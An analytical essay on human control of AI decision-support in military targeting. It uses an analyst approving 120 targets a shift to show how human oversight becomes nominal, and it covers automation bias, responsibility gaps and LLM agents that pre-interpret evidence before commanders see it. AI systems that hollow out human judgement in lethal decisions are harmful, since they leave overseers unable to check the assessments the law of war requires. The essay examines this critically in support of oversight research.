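A few months later, headquarters wants more targets. The system now proposes 120 in a shift, which leaves four minutes for each, and the analyst can no longer open the other sources from her desk. A similar house comes up. She sees a phone, four nights and a confidence score of 91%. She approves it, and by the end of the shift she has approved all 120.

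The analyst uses the same software in both shifts and is in the loop throughout, but in the second she has lost most of her deliberative space. The log of that shift may even look better, with a named person beside every target. In Geneva, Bode described control as "nominal" when people seem to perform an important function but lack the "time, information, or cognitive capacity" to do it. The analyst lacks time and information from the start, and after several hours at this pace she probably lacks cognitive capacity too.

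The practice has moved towards machine agency even though nobody changed the machine, so testing the software alone would miss the problem. Limiting the number of targets per shift might help. Bode recommended that users be able to check a system's output against other data and challenge it, partly so that they keep their skills.

The AutoNorms submission describes two further ways the space can shrink. Software that makes recommendations narrows the options people consider. The analyst can accept or reject the house, but her screen does not show the option of watching it for another week. The system may also be part of a network, in which a second AI system writes the summary she reads and a third selects the footage she sees.

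### Consequences and recommendations

Bode expects operational, ethical and legal consequences. Operationally, people tend to trust an automated system's output more than their own judgement, and this "automation bias" grows under pressure. Large amounts of data also strengthen this bias, as does the wish to fight at machine speed, which makes human thought seem like a delay. The AutoNorms team adds that AI systems often malfunction and may have been trained on data that do not fit the place where soldiers use them.

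The ethical concern is that people may lose some of their capacity to judge right and wrong while others still blame them. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is officially in charge of a decision but has little influence over it. The analyst would be in this position if an inquiry found her name beside the house. Armies might also come to see her second shift as normal, in the way AutoNorms described for air defence.

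The legal difficulty is that international law is based on human accountability. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. If the software did most of the sorting and the analyst had four minutes, it is unclear whether anyone made those assessments.

Bode asks militaries to acknowledge distributed agency in their planning documents, map their own practices along the spectrum and work out which ones are a problem. She suggests, for example, that machine agency may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. She wants militaries then to write principles and practical guidelines, and to train their staff. In its UN submission, the AutoNorms team also wanted states to map harmful practices as well as good ones, and to involve academics and civil society.

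These steps are sensible, but they leave much of the judgement to the organisations that want the software. A military under pressure to produce targets may map the analyst's second shift accurately and still decide it is acceptable.

### The military case for teaming

Armed forces have good reasons to want this technology, because they collect more data than their staff can read and some struggle to recruit. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025), a study by two NATO centres, looks for ways to combine the strengths of humans and machines in command. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would handle the technical detail, and people would spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. For example, an analyst who needed only a minute for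 each simple case could spend an hour on each doubtful house.

Bode accepts that interaction with AI can benefit human agency as well as harm it, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and the Exercise of Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), SDU's announcement of a talk she gave that April. She disputes the idea that a military can simply add human strengths to machine strengths because, on her account, working together changes what the human contributes. By contrast, *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls a team's agency "the sum of human and artificial intelligence".

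The two camps are closer than this suggests. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), which argues for teaming, grants the machine only "a degree of agency". In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, US Army War College teachers Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf in effect list what humans and machines each do best, assigning data processing to machines and command to humans. But they too warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are efficient in the short term and strategically disastrous.

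The weak point in Bode's argument is that she explains how software can narrow people's judgement but does not compare this with how they judge without it. An analyst with 120 raw reports and no software also has four minutes for each, and would probably miss things that the software finds. Whether AI reduces deliberative space depends a lot on what commanders do with the time it saves. Bode is right to worry if they demand more targets, as they might given the wish to fight at machine speed.

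### Davidovic's alternative

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, also thinks that talk of human control needs more precision, but she wants to classify its forms. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) argues that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control AI before they can write rules that anyone can act on. In the analyst's case, one person might set the permitted types of target, another might approve each building, and a third might be able to call off the attack.

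This would probably be easier to use than Bode's spectrum. An official who buys software can require all three kinds of control in a contract but cannot easily specify a point on a spectrum. But a taxonomy alone would not reveal what went wrong in the second shift, because "approves each building" describes both shifts. The two approaches work best together, with the taxonomy used to identify the human roles and HuMach's questions used to find out whether people can perform them.

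Davidovic has since taken a stricter position than Bode. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) is about agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps, use tools and repeat the process until they reach a goal. If a commander asks such an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent can choose which sensors to use, decide which of the conflicting readings to trust and return an answer. The commander can still reject that answer, but the agent has already interpreted the evidence. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions, particularly for combining data and managing battles. She rejects a ban as unrealistic.

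This is a problem for Bode's suggestion that machine agency may matter less in data processing. If Davidovic is right, people lose much of their judgement at the processing stage. Bode's own complaint that loop thinking neglects data preparation also counts against the suggestion, which was probably a mistake, at least for agents of this kind. Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents, but they are interested. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

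### Can anyone measure distributed agency?

Bode's spectrum has no units, and she gives no rule for placing a real practice on it. The five practices in her diagram, labelled P1 to P5, are only illustrations. Two observers could agree on every fact about the analyst's second shift and still put it at different points. The team comes closest to a reply when it advises mapping practices, but it assumes that somebody can tell where they belong.

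Researchers have had more success with human control. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* uses repertory grids, which are structured interviews in which people compare examples and describe how they differ. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares individual military systems on six indicators to find the conditions that preserve, weaken or remove meaningful human control. It relies on public or credible reports and leaves out classified systems, a limit that HuMach is likely to share.

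Deliberative space seems easier to measure than distributed agency. Researchers could record how long an analyst has for each target, how many independent sources she can open and how often she rejects a proposal. They could also plant errors in an exercise and count how many she catches. No single figure would be enough, because people can sometimes judge well with little time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess a computer's warning of American missiles, and he correctly decided that it was false (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). But if all of these figures fell after a new system arrived, that would be good evidence that the space had shrunk.

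### Who is responsible?

If a person and a machine share agency, a commander might argue that they share responsibility too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls this concern a "responsibility gap", in which human-AI teams distribute agency in ways that obscure who is responsible. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz insists that responsibility in warfare "remains a human affair".

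Bode partly concedes the point. She writes that distributed agency reinforces existing worries about responsibility gaps, but that recognising it does not mean giving up the demand for high-quality human agency. The two positions are compatible because distributed agency is about who and what influenced a decision, while responsibility is about who has to answer for it, as a ship's captain may have to for a collision that happened while he was asleep.

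The team's more practical reply is to look for responsible people earlier in a system's life. Conn and Bode (2025) argue in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that the debate has focused on the moment of use and undervalued the human decisions before it. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) set out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns that arise at stages from before development to review after use. In the analyst's case, this approach would mean also considering the decisions of the engineers who chose how much a phone signal counts and the commander who raised the number of targets to 120. The records that Bode called for in Geneva would help an inquiry trace those decisions.

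This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not settle how much each person is to blame. If twenty people each made a small, defensible choice, a criminal court might convict none of them. The approach seems better suited to holding institutions to account and preventing future mistakes.

### What the team has published, and for which project

Much of the team's work on these questions is credited to the European projects. The AutoNorms submission to the UN, for example, explains distributed agency in almost the same terms as Bode's brief, which it cites on this point, but acknowledges only AutoNorms funding. Bode and colleagues credit AutoNorms in the lifecycle article's funding statement, while CORDIS's *Governing AI Technologies in Weapon Systems from the Bottom Up* lists the article under AutoPractices, along with Conn and Bode's article and the best-practices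 toolkit.

| Date | Output | Project |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Review of military decision-support systems | AutoNorms |
| January 2025 | Bode's policy brief | HuMach, AutoNorms and AutoPractices, all in the author's biography |
| February 2025 | Nadibaidze's blog post on control and agency | HuMach |
| 2025 | Submission to the UN | AutoNorms |
| Announced July 2025 | Paper on control and agency by Bode, Nadibaidze and Blanchard | Probably HuMach |
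| October 2025 | Article on agency across the lifecycle | AutoNorms and AutoPractices |
| October 2025 | Conn and Bode's article on responsibility | AutoPractices |
| January 2026 | Best-practices toolkit | AutoPractices |
| June 2026 | Bode's remarks in Geneva | AutoPractices, for the recommendations |

The blog post is the most clearly attributable to HuMach, which published it on its website and called it "our first". On its account, HuMach announced the paper with Blanchard as part of the work of "HuMach's" Bode. It introduced the policy brief in the same way, but the brief mentions HuMach only in Bode's biography, which doesn't show who paid for the brief.

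Reposts on the account are weaker evidence of HuMach's output. In May 2025 it shared news of Nadibaidze's article on international law and norms for an Oxford series on AI in society, but it also shared Hendrik Huelss's post about Google's AI principles for the AutoNorms blog, so a repost doesn't show that the work came from HuMach. In the same month, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain published a note on human control by Bode (2025) in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Bode sits on the commission and may have written the note in that role rather than for HuMach.

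*Who acts?* (2026), a paper at a British International Studies Association conference in June, argues that humans and AI systems jointly constitute agency, which is very close to HuMach's first objective. But the conference page lists no speakers and does not mention HuMach.
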